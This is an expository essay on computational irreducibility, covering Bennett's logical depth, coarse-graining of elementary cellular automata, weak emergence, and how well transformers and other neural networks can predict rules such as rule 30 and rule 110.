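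These limits apply even if the universe has finitely many states and the device can compute more than any Turing machine, so they don't depend on how much computation a simulation takes. They still allow a great deal of prediction, since a device that cannot predict its own answers might predict the weather perfectly.

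## Irreducibility and logical depth

Every row that rule 30 produces from one black cell has a short description, consisting of the rule, the starting row and the step number. If rule 30 has no shortcut, computing the row from that description takes a long time. In 1988 Charles Bennett of IBM defined strings with this property as logically *deep*. Depth differs from irreducibility, because a process can be irreducible without producing any deep states.

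### Short descriptions

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program, depends little on the programming language. A program written for one universal machine also runs on another if we put a translator in front of it. The translator's length doesn't depend on the program, so the string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a complexity below 980 bits.

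Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the shortest program for a string may be extremely slow even when a longer program that contains the string can print it quickly. Andrei Kolmogorov saw this as a drawback in his first paper on the subject, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes. He expected that some objects would have short programs, but that all of these would take unrealistically long to run. He promised another paper on the question but never published it.

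### Bennett's definition

Bennett treats each program that outputs a string as a possible explanation of how the string arose. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. This suggests defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program.

This definition is unstable because a program only a few bits longer might run much faster, as *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) points out. Suppose a string's shortest program is 5,000 bits long and takes a trillion steps, while another program is 5,003 bits long and takes a million. A random guess gets the three extra bits right one time in eight, so the string is poor evidence that a trillion-step computation took place. Switching to another computer could also change which of the two programs is shorter.

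Bennett therefore added a *significance level*. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls a string d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. In the example, the fast program can't be compressed by much more than three bits, because a compressed version would also describe the string, and no description of the string has fewer than 5,000 bits. The string is therefore not deep at a significance level of, say, 100 bits.

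An earlier version of the definition considered all programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) notes that Bennett settled on the condition about how far the program itself can be compressed. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes depth in terms of probability. If we write programs by tossing coins and keep those that output the string, the string is deep with 20 bits of confidence when fewer than about one in a million of the programs we keep finish quickly.

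The significance level allowed Bennett to prove a *slow growth law*. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

Depth can still depend heavily on the significance level chosen, so a figure for a string's depth means little without that level. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prove that for some strings, raising the level by one bit reduces the depth by more than any computable function of the string's length. At level zero, the depth of an n-bit string can exceed every such function. At a level high enough to allow the program that prints the string, the depth is only about n log n. Only about n one-bit steps separate these two levels, so at least one step must account for a large part of the fall.

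### Four strings

The table gives the length of the shortest program and the running time of programs close to that length, ignoring constants. Logarithms are to base 2.

| String | Shortest program | Running time | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| n zeros | About log n bits for most n | About n steps | Both |
| n coin tosses | About n bits | About n steps | Both, for almost all strings but not for any particular long one |
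| Row n of rule 30 | About log n bits for most n | Between 2n and n² steps | The length and both limits; a time near n² is a conjecture |
| Halting record of the first n Turing machines | Between log n and 2 log n bits for most n | More than any computable function of n | Both |

A program that prints a million zeros contains the number 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, and a loop that prints 0. The string is shallow because the program does little besides print. Zwirn and Delahaye write that such a string always has low depth for its length, but there are exceptions at low significance levels. A few numbers n have a description much shorter than log n bits, but computing n from it takes a very long time, so the shortest program for n zeros is slow. A significance level above about log n bits allows the program that contains the digits of n, so every string of zeros is shallow at that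 level.

The results of a million coin tosses are shallow for the opposite reason. They almost certainly have no short description, so a program that lists the results and prints them is close to the shortest one and runs quickly.

Row n of rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, because the cells at both ends are always black. The row's length therefore determines n, so for most n the row's description can't be much shorter than log n bits. The program that simulates rule 30 comes within a constant of this length. It performs about a trillion updates to produce row 1,000,000, whereas writing the row takes about two million steps. Nobody knows whether a program of similar length could produce the row in close to two million steps. The same uncertainty applies to Bennett's own example of a string that may be deep, the second million digits of π.

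The halting record has a 1 in place i if the ith Turing machine halts and a 0 if it doesn't. No program can compute the record's first n digits from n alone, but those digits have a short description. For the first million machines, it is enough to know how many halt, a number of at most 20 binary digits. We can run all the machines in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. This takes as long as the slowest machine that halts. No computable function of n bounds that time, because otherwise we could run every machine up to the bound and solve the halting problem.

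A diagonal argument shows that no other short program is fast. Suppose some program shorter than m bits could always produce the record within a computable time limit. We could run every program that short up to the limit and list the outputs. The list would have fewer than 2ᵐ entries, one of them correct. We can design m of the first n machines to compute this list, find a pattern of m halts and non-halts that no entry gives for those machines, and then halt or run forever to match that pattern. The true record is then missing from the list, a contradiction. In the usual numberings m can be a fixed fraction of n, so every fast program needs a number of bits proportional to n.

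The count of halting machines is itself shallow, since a program can print the count's 20 bits immediately. A string can allow a long computation without containing evidence that anyone has carried it out. Bennett calls strings that start long computations "ambitious" and notes that they can even be random.

Bennett also gives an algorithm that produces deep strings. It simulates every program for up to 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string that programs generated by coin tosses produce within that time with a probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2ᴺ strings can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more. The output is 2ᴺ-deep with nearly N/2 bits of confidence because the algorithm has a short description. But the algorithm takes doubly exponential time in N, so like the hard problems in the time hierarchy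 theorem, it has no use outside the proof.

### Defining irreducibility by depth

Bennett calls an object deep only if there is "no shortcut path" that reconstructs it from a concise description. A rock can contain evidence that it is millions of years old and still be shallow if a computer could simulate its aging quickly. Rule 90 can run for a million steps from one black cell without producing a deep row, because a fast program can compute any cell from the digits of the step number. If a process has no such program, we expect its states to become deeper as it runs.

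Zwirn and Delahaye tried to turn this idea into a definition. They first considered Kolmogorov complexity alone, requiring the complexity of row n to exceed that of n by some constant. This is too weak, because rule 254, which just adds a black cell at each end of the row, can meet the requirement. The rows of both rule 254 and rule 30 have the same complexity as n to within a constant.

Their next attempt required every row to be deeper than the one before it. But an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a shallow row, so they instead required a depth of at least order n² for infinitely many n, and later rejected that version too.

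One reason is that a process might output only one bit at each step, as rule 30's center column does. A program that prints 0 or 1 is short and fast, so no single bit is deep. Zwirn gives another example based on powers of 3. In binary, the first five are 11, 1001, 11011, 1010001 and 11110011. Counting from the right, the first bit of the first number, the second bit of the second and so on are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. At each step the process outputs 1 if the sum of these bits so far is odd and 0 if it is even, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Zwirn thinks it "could well be" irreducible, because a program seems to need all the earlier outputs. But a program could add the bits in reverse order, just as it can multiply the factors of n! in any order, so the process may fail his definition even if it has no shortcut.

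Two strings can also be deep together even if each is shallow on its own. Bennett XORs a deep string x with a random string r of the same length to get a third string, y. Both r and y are almost certainly random and therefore shallow, but XORing them gives back x, so the pair is deep.

The other reason is that depth allows a different program for each state. For example, the millionth prime is 15,485,863, which has 24 binary digits. A program that contains those digits and prints them is only slightly longer than one that contains the 20 binary digits of 1,000,000 and finds the prime, and it finishes almost immediately. The same is true of most primes, so most are shallow. But each needs its own program, and someone who has only n must still find the nth prime. Irreducibility concerns a single program that works for every n, as Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition requires.

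Printing a stored copy of row n of rule 30 doesn't work as a similar shortcut, because the program would have to contain the whole row, which has far more than log n bits. But there are enough programs of about log n bits to assign a different one to each row, and each might produce its row quickly even if no algorithm could find the right program from n.

States can become shallower as a process runs. A reversible automaton on a ring of 10,000 cells might take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to return to its starting row. A typical step number has about 10,000 binary digits, so describing a row by its step number is no shorter than listing its cells. Bennett concludes that a state from late in such a cycle is shallow because the evidence of its long history has disappeared.

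### What remains of the link

Depth at high enough significance levels still implies that no shortcut exists. Suppose a 2,000-bit program could compute row n of rule 30 in n^1.5 steps. The program and the digits of n would together give a fast description of row n, about log n + 2,000 bits long. For most n, no other description of the row could be shorter by much more than 2,000 bits, because the row determines n and most numbers n have no description much shorter than log n bits. Most rows would then have a depth of at most about n^1.5 at a significance level of, say, 3,000 bits.

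A longer shortcut program would need a higher level. But if most rows had a depth of order n² at every fixed level, no program of any length could compute the rows in n^1.5 steps. Proving that the rows are this deep would therefore be one way to prove that rule 30 has no shortcut for whole rows. Such a proof would be harder than necessary, because it would also have to rule out separate fast programs for individual rows. It would not show that every program computes the earlier rows, because depth measures only computation time.

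### Why neither quantity can be computed

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million. But by definition, no program that short can output such a string.

We can still prove that a string has low complexity by finding a short program that outputs it, but in general we can't prove that its complexity is high, because a short program that has been running for years might eventually halt and output the string.

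Depth has the opposite asymmetry. To prove that a string is d-deep, we can run every program for up to d steps. There are only finitely many to try, because a program can't read more than d bits in d steps. For each one that outputs the string, we then look for a description at least s bits shorter. Bennett says this takes exponential effort, but it works if the string is deep. To prove that a string is shallow, we would have to show that some fast program can't be compressed, which is impossible in general. Even a proof that one row of rule 30 is deep wouldn't show whether the other rows are.

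A system with N cells can run for up to about 2ᴺ steps before it repeats, but nobody has proved that any such system produces states whose depth grows faster than every power of N. The obstacle is the unsolved problem of whether everything computable with a polynomial amount of memory is also computable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists doubt that it is. Many also believe that cryptographically strong pseudorandom generators exist, whose outputs no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If they do, Bennett argues, systems with limited memory can produce exponentially deep states.

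## Predicting coarse features of an irreducible system

A program might predict coarse features of a cellular automaton, such as where large black areas will be, even if no program can compute its exact rows quickly. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of all 256 elementary rules. They found descriptions for 240, but many contain very little information.

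### Evolving and mapping in either order

*Coarse-graining* means replacing groups of small parts by single larger ones and keeping only some of the information. Israeli and Goldenfeld cut a row into blocks of N cells and choose a map P that gives every possible block a color. With N = 3 there are eight possible blocks, and P might make 111 black and the other seven white. They then look for a new automaton B that predicts the mapped colors. For any three neighboring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃, it has to satisfy

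P(x₂ after N steps) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

The left side runs the original automaton for N steps and then maps the middle block. The right side maps all three blocks and then runs B for one step. The three blocks determine the left side because influence spreads by at most one cell per step. If the two sides always agree, anyone who needs only the mapped colors can map the starting row once and run B from then on.

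The attempt fails if two sets of three blocks have the same mapped colors but lead to different colors for the middle block. One pattern in B would then have two results, so we have to try another map or another block size.

The method works for rule 146, for example. This rule makes a cell black when the pattern above it is 001, 100 or 111, and from most starting states the result looks random. We use N = 3 and the map that makes only the block 111 black. To find B, we need to know when a block will be 111 three steps later.

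Suppose three neighboring cells are black, and call the five cells that determined them a, b, c, d and e. Then abc, bcd and cde must each be 001, 100 or 111. If abc is 001, bcd begins with 01, which none of the three patterns does. If abc is 100, bcd begins with 00 and must be 001, but then cde begins with 01. So abc must be 111, which means bcd and cde are 111 too. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five black cells in a row, five only from seven, and seven only from nine.

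A block is thus all black after three steps exactly when the block and both its neighbors were all black at the start. In the mapped colors, a cell turns black exactly when it and both its neighbors are black, which is rule 128. Here are three steps of rule 146, with the mapped colors on the right:

```
step 0    111 111 111 111 101      1 1 1 1 0
step 1     11 111 111 111 00
step 2      1 111 111 110 1
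step 3        111 111 100            1 1 0
```

Rule 128 turns 1 1 1 1 0 into 1 1 0 in a single step, as it should. It also has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when every cell within t places was black at the start. So we can tell whether a block in rule 146 will be all black at step n by checking about 2n starting cells, whereas simulation takes on the order of n² updates.

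### What the searches found

Excluding the two maps that give every block the same color, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to map blocks of N cells to two colors. That is 14 maps for N = 2, 65,534 for N = 4 and more than four billion for N = 5. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all the maps up to N = 4. For larger blocks, they merged two block values into one color and then merged any others that the equation required. This usually produces an automaton with many colors.

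The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of these rules that swap left and right, black and white, or both. They suspect that they failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Rules 30, 45 and 106 produce patterns that look random, but rule 154 does not, and rule 146 looks random yet has a coarse description. So how a rule's pattern looks does not show whether the rule has a coarse description.

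*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search for two-color descriptions to N = 7. Trying every map of that size would take about 10²⁸ years at a thousandth of a second per map. The paper's program instead chooses colors for one block at a time and checks whether the choices so far conflict.

For example, suppose we want to turn rule 196 into rule 192 with N = 2, and we have made 00 white and 01 black. If we start with the three blocks 00 01 00, two steps of rule 196 leave the middle block at 01, which is black. But the three blocks map to white, black, white, and rule 192 turns the middle cell white. The program can therefore reject all four maps that begin with these two choices. Some choices also force others, which saves more time. The order of the choices matters a great deal. In one search with N = 7, starting with a different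 block reduced the number of comparisons from 241,000 to 60.

The search, run on a laptop, found 56 new pairs of rules with N = 5 or 6 and none with N = 7. It left 20 elementary rules without a coarse description: the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld had also left without one, plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. Song and Grochow presume that those four need larger blocks, but they may instead need more than two colors, which this search excluded. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule such as rule 30 has no coarse description at any block size.

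The new descriptions are all very simple. Thirty-two of the 56 lead to rules 0 and 255, which give every cell the same color after one step. Another 12 lead to rule 204, which never changes any cell. The rest lead to rules that flip every cell, shift the whole row sideways, or steadily shrink areas of one color.

### What a coarse description is worth

Rule 110 is one of the 32. Its map depends on the block 01010, which the rule can never produce. Rule 110 makes a cell white only under 000, 100 or 111, and working through the cases as we did for rule 146 shows that no seven cells lead to 01010. If we map this block to black and all others to white, the mapped row is white from the first step onward, so it follows rule 0. This prediction is correct forever, but we learn from it only that one block of five cells won't appear.

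Israeli and Goldenfeld also found descriptions of rule 110 that keep almost all of its detail. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, their longer paper of 2006, they reduce the 4,096 possible blocks of twelve cells to 2,965 colors. They merge only blocks whose differences don't affect the long-term pattern, so the new automaton is as hard to predict as the old one. It has a twelfth as many cells and takes one step for every twelve of rule 110's, so it needs only 1/144 as many updates. But this saving is only a constant factor, and each update uses a table with about 26 billion entries.

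A map from a complicated rule to a simple one has to discard details that affect the future. In rule 146, replacing one block that is not all black with another such block can change the pattern over an ever larger area. But the mapped colors stay the same, because none of these changes creates or destroys an all-black block.

Even the description of rule 146 has limited use. If the starting cells are set by fair coin tosses, the chance that a given block is all black is 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 2⁶³ after thirty. The forecast is therefore white almost everywhere, and white means only that a block will not be all black. For this reason, Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, evaluate coarse-grainings by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the mapped row is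 always white.

A better example is rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the road into pairs of cells and keep only the number of cars in each pair. This produces a three-color automaton that shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed.

They also found a universal automaton whose coarse description is less trivial than rule 110's. It has 14 colors and comes from an earlier construction that leaves part of the rule table undefined. When they filled in the missing entries by having cells keep their color, pairs of cells mapped to a four-color automaton in which nothing ever changes. This description shows three kinds of permanent structure but leaves out the structures that move.

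Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all automata have coarse descriptions if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for blocks of seven cells has about two million entries, but the eight entries of an elementary rule determine all of them. They argue that a table this regular should be easier to coarse-grain than a random one. For blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-color description, compared with one in 16 million random four-color automata. In their experiments on other automata, regular tables were also easier to coarse-grain, even when the map had to make exactly half the block values black.

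In one experiment, the share of automata with a block that they can never produce after enough steps approached 100% as N grew. But a missing block guarantees only a trivial map to rule 0, and rule 30 has no missing block of any size. In rule 30, we can always work out the old color of a cell's left neighbor from the cell's new color and the old colors of the cell and its right neighbor. We can therefore choose the two rightmost cells freely and work leftward to find a row that leads to any given block. The same argument, sometimes with left and right reversed, applies to all 16 rules for which no coarse-graining was found.

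The gas law does much better than most of these descriptions. A container of air holds around 10²³ molecules, but the law gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Scaling laws are similarly coarse, since they predict a language model's average error but not its answer to a particular question.

Yet the gas law, one of the most useful coarse descriptions in physics, would fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's test, while the coarse description that turns rule 110 into rule 0 passes. The test allows no exceptions. If every molecule happened to be moving toward the same wall, the pressure there would briefly be far higher than the law predicts. Physicists can ignore such arrangements because they are extremely rare.

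### Emergence and graded prediction

Pressure is a property of a gas as a whole, not of a single molecule. Philosophers call a feature of a whole *emergent* if it seems new or unpredictable even to someone who knows all about the parts. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that emergence is only ignorance that better theories will remove. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) proposed a more lasting kind. A feature is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the parts and their interactions is to simulate them.

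Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the idea with a pendulum and a pinball machine. A formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but predicting a pinball's path seems to require following it from bumper to bumper. Before trigonometry, the pendulum had no known formula either, so a future mathematician might find one for pinball. Bedau needs a reason to think this can't happen, and he relies on computational irreducibility for one.

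Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, also defines emergence by the lack of any way to shorten a simulation, and argues that this makes emergence an objective property. He adds that the interesting cases have stable regularities at a higher level. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, similarly requires that the large-scale states have a short description. Without such a condition, the exact arrangement of cells in a disordered row could count as emergent just because it is hard to compute.

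Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, meaning prediction in every case, with complete precision or indefinitely far into the future. Scientists never achieve that, and their predictions are better or worse by degrees. His example of a way to measure this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each day's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its actual value, which is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these daily scores and ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

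Here are the scores of four forecasters over ten rainy days:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% rain every day | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% rain on six days, 60% sun on four | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% rain on six days, 90% sun on four | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% sun every day | 2 |

On days when Cautious favors the right outcome, its score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and on the other days it is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, averaging 0.48. Bold favors the right outcome equally often but scores worse because it is overconfident. A forecaster who said 50% every day would score 0.5, better than Bold and only slightly worse than Cautious.

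An irreducible process can still allow useful and very accurate approximate predictions. Suppose a process's value at step n is 10n, plus 1 if rule 30's center cell is black at that step. Computing the exact value is as hard as computing the center cell, but 10n is never off by more than 1. At step one million, for example, the value is either 10,000,000 or 10,000,001.

In 2008 Bedau specified that he meant accurate and complete derivations. Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that this makes every physical system emergent, because nobody can predict any real system perfectly. But Bedau could apply his definition to models instead of real objects. Noise affects both a real pendulum and a real pinball machine, but an ideal pendulum has an exact formula and a model of pinball may not. Cellular automata have no noise, and among them rule 254 has a perfect shortcut while rule 30 has no known one. So the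 definition does distinguish between systems. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that a purely theoretical difference can't explain why some real phenomena look emergent and others don't, and this objection still stands.

Accepting less accurate predictions does not always make prediction easier. A forecaster who gives 50% for every cell of rule 30's center column scores 0.5, and nobody has found a method that scores noticeably lower with much less computation than simulation. Time-lock puzzles use the result of a long series of squarings to hide a message. Cryptographers similarly assume that nobody can guess a bit of that result with better than even odds without doing the squarings, because such guesses might reveal part of the message.

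If these assumptions are right, some features cannot be usefully predicted until the simulation is finished. This is close to the property Bedau wants, but it is stronger than irreducibility, and nobody has proved that rule 30 or pinball has it.

Bedau also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by how much simulation a feature requires. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that this amount depends on arbitrary choices, such as what counts as one step. Comparing growth rates instead would remove much of this arbitrariness, because a feature that takes about log n steps remains easier than one that takes n, however many tapes the Turing machine has. This would give a rough scale but no way to compare two particular runs.

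### Whether better variables are always available

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, goes further than Tabatabaei Ghomi. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that irreducibility reflects "our failure to identify the relevant variables and control parameters" and is not absolute. The logistic map at parameter 4 fits this view because it has no obvious shortcut until we rewrite its values in terms of an angle. But his example of supposed irreducibility is rule 110, and Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom he cites on coarse-graining, found only trivial or equally complicated descriptions of that rule.

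P-complete systems are a better test, because a P-completeness proof covers every algorithm and therefore every choice of variables. If we could compute some set of variables, jump ahead to a later step, and read off the answer, all quickly in parallel, we would have a fast parallel algorithm for the prediction problem. If that problem is P-complete, no such algorithm can work from every starting state unless P equals NC.

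Even an average can be hard to predict. In Moore's three-dimensional majority-vote automaton, wires and gates can evaluate any circuit. The circuit's output can feed a long wire that winds back and forth through a large region. If the output is 1, the signal travels along the wire and turns a fixed share of the region's cells to 1; otherwise the region stays as it was. Predicting the region's average value, even roughly, is then as hard as evaluating the circuit.

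Sornette could answer that such starting states are rare. A grid filled at random almost never contains a working circuit, and simple averages may describe it well. His claim is therefore plausible for typical states of many systems, including gases, but not for every state.

Computers are among the exceptions, because engineers design their circuits and know which variables matter. The bits in a chip's memory leave out nearly everything about its electrons, but they are enough to predict what the chip will do next. Someone who knows all the bits still has to run the program to find out its result, unless the program has a shortcut.

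## Neural networks as predictors of complex processes

Engineers train a neural network by showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match them. Nobody has to supply a formula, so a network might find a shortcut that people have missed. But a network that predicts a process well may instead be simulating it, or getting only its coarse features right. Knowing how many steps a network can compute in sequence helps distinguish these three possibilities.

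### Depth

A neural network computes in layers, each using the results of the one before. The calculations within a layer can run in parallel. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in the input can gather information from many others within a single layer. A forward pass is one run from input to output. In each pass, a transformer with 60 layers uses the same 60 layers whether it reads ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or a hundred thousand.

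Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this limit implies by comparing transformers with circuits of *threshold gates*. A threshold gate counts its active inputs and tests whether there are at least, or at most, a certain number. With enough of these gates, two rounds are sufficient to find the parity of n bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), whereas combining the bits in pairs takes about log n rounds. For eight bits, eight gates test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3, at most 3, and so on up to 7. Exactly four tests succeed if the number is even, and five if it is odd, because an odd number passes both tests that use it as the threshold. A final gate that needs five active inputs then gives the answer.

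The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. TC⁰ is part of NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, and predicting rule 110 is P-complete. So if such a transformer could predict rule 110 from every starting row in one forward pass, P would equal NC. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers in TC⁰ when they answer without writing out intermediate steps.

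The theorem concerns exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. The theorem also doesn't rule out predicting rule 30 in one pass, because nobody has proved that rule 30 is P-complete.

It also doesn't apply to a transformer that reads its own output, as language models do when they write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*). Each new token takes another forward pass, which can build on the earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by the same two researchers, shows that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. With about log n tokens, it can solve only problems that need very little memory. With a number proportional to n, it can run any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*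 (2026) summarizes their result, it can solve exactly the problems in P. These include predicting rule 110, but a model that does this by writing out each row is simulating the rule.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* concludes that progress on many important tasks requires more successive steps of computation, not just more parallel computation. Some of its evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of width 256 outperformed one with four layers of width 4,096. On mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens.

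The paper also proves a theorem about diffusion models, which turn noise into an image or text through many small corrections, made one after another. If the network that makes the corrections is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, however many corrections it makes. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the input. The paper also calls transformers "provably incapable" of predicting cellular automata in general, but this depends on the unproven assumption that P is larger than NC. The paper says that many particular cases may be easy and that approximate answers may be good enough.

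### Shortcuts that networks learn

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked whether training finds shortcuts that are known to exist. They proved that a transformer with about log T layers can run any finite-state machine on T symbols by combining steps in pairs, and that for many machines a fixed number of layers is enough. The exceptions are machines that contain certain complicated groups of permutations, unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals a larger class that most researchers believe is different. The smallest such group consists of 60 permutations of five objects, so a machine with only five states can be an exception.

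They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to memorize every possibility. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs gave the right states more than 99% of the time on new sequences. The networks had far fewer layers than the sequences had symbols, so they could not have been updating the state one symbol at a time.

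In one case, Liu and colleagues could see part of the trained network's method. The machine tracks a walker on a short line with a wall at each end, who stays put when a move would hit a wall. The walker's position can be worked out from the last wall the walker hit and the sum of the moves since then. Some of the network's components picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as in a two-layer solution the researchers had derived mathematically.

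So training can find a shortcut that nobody specified. But mathematicians already knew that all these machines had shortcuts, and the shortcuts reduce only parallel time, since the network still has to read all 100 symbols. The learned shortcuts were also unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. On the parity task, accuracy fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network counts the ones but has learned which counts are odd only for the counts it has seen. Accuracy did not fall in this way for a recurrent network, which updates its state after every symbol, or for a transformer trained to write down each state. The learned shortcuts therefore don't meet the definition used for processes, which requires a shortcut to work for every n.

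### Networks trained on cellular automata

Cellular automata are a harder test because the number of possible rows doubles with every added cell. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained a network to predict a later row from ten successive rows of 20 cells. Despite the title, each cell depends on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules rather than the 256 elementary ones. The 100,000 test examples used only rules that were absent from the 950,000 training examples, so the network had to infer each rule from the ten rows and then apply it.

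A follow-up, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), repeated the task with a stricter score that counts a prediction as correct only if all 20 cells are right. Both studies used four-layer transformers for their main tests:

| Rows ahead | Cells correct (Burtsev) | Whole rows correct (*Beyond Memorization*) | Layers needed (Burtsev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | Under 75% | Under 25% | 7 |
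| 4 | Under 75% | Under 25% | 10 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which networks of different depths had to produce all four rows at once. Even when Burtsev included the rule in the input, a four-layer network predicted nearly every cell correctly one and two rows ahead but only about 75% of cells at three. The difficulty seems to be in applying the rule repeatedly, and each further row required two or three more layers.

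In *Beyond Memorization*, making the network wider hardly helped. Adding layers improved predictions three rows ahead up to about 12 layers, but predictions four rows ahead stayed poor even with 16. This is worse than Burtsev's result with ten layers would suggest, perhaps because these networks had to predict only the distant row, not the ones in between. When the researchers instead trained a network to write out the intermediate rows, it correctly predicted over 90% of whole rows up to four steps ahead.

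These results are consistent with the networks simulating the rules, using a few layers for each step. But they are weak evidence that the rules have no shortcuts. A single network had to handle billions of rules, so a shortcut that works for only a few would barely improve its score. For example, only 32 of the 4.3 billion rules are additive, like rule 90.

The follow-up also tested language models on a version in words, where friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to their neighbors' hands in the previous round. With seven friends and elementary rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 72% of rounds one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead. Because it could write out the rounds in between, the small drop suggests that most of its mistakes came from getting the rule wrong. With 20 friends and five-cell rules, no model reached 10%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,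 so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the process. According to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), Springer and Kenyon found in 2021 that standard networks could not reliably learn even one step of the Game of Life unless they were much larger than the rule requires. One step is trivial to compute, so irreducibility does not explain this failure. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary transformers. On its test with unseen worlds, a transformer with 925,000 parameters scored 85.6 and one with 6.58 million scored 52.7. A network with 3,800 parameters, designed to use nearby cells and time steps, scored 100.

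A network's success can also be misleading. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network on single steps of rule 110 and infers that its design can carry out any computation. A network that has learned the one-step rule can indeed apply it repeatedly, but this is ordinary simulation, and it takes more computation than using a lookup table.

For his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could predict the later states of a cellular automaton without computing every step. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton 64 cells wide. The network was given the first half of each pattern and had to continue it. It usually predicted simple behavior correctly. Its predictions of complicated behavior were often "vaguely right" but missed the details, and small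 errors made everything after them wrong.

Wolfram sees this as what irreducibility would lead us to expect. But he gives no accuracy figures, and one network trained on one automaton cannot show that no other would succeed. He also notes that the network's error sometimes dropped suddenly during training, as if it had discovered something, and that he can't rule out more such drops. He expects AI to be good at finding the parts of a system's behavior that have shortcuts, but nobody has reported a network that found one for rule 30.

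### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is the most impressive case of networks outdoing simulation. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion in steps of several minutes, which takes a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialized chip. DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than the leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs that physical model, put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025. ECMWF reported that the learned model was up to 20% more accurate than the physical one on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

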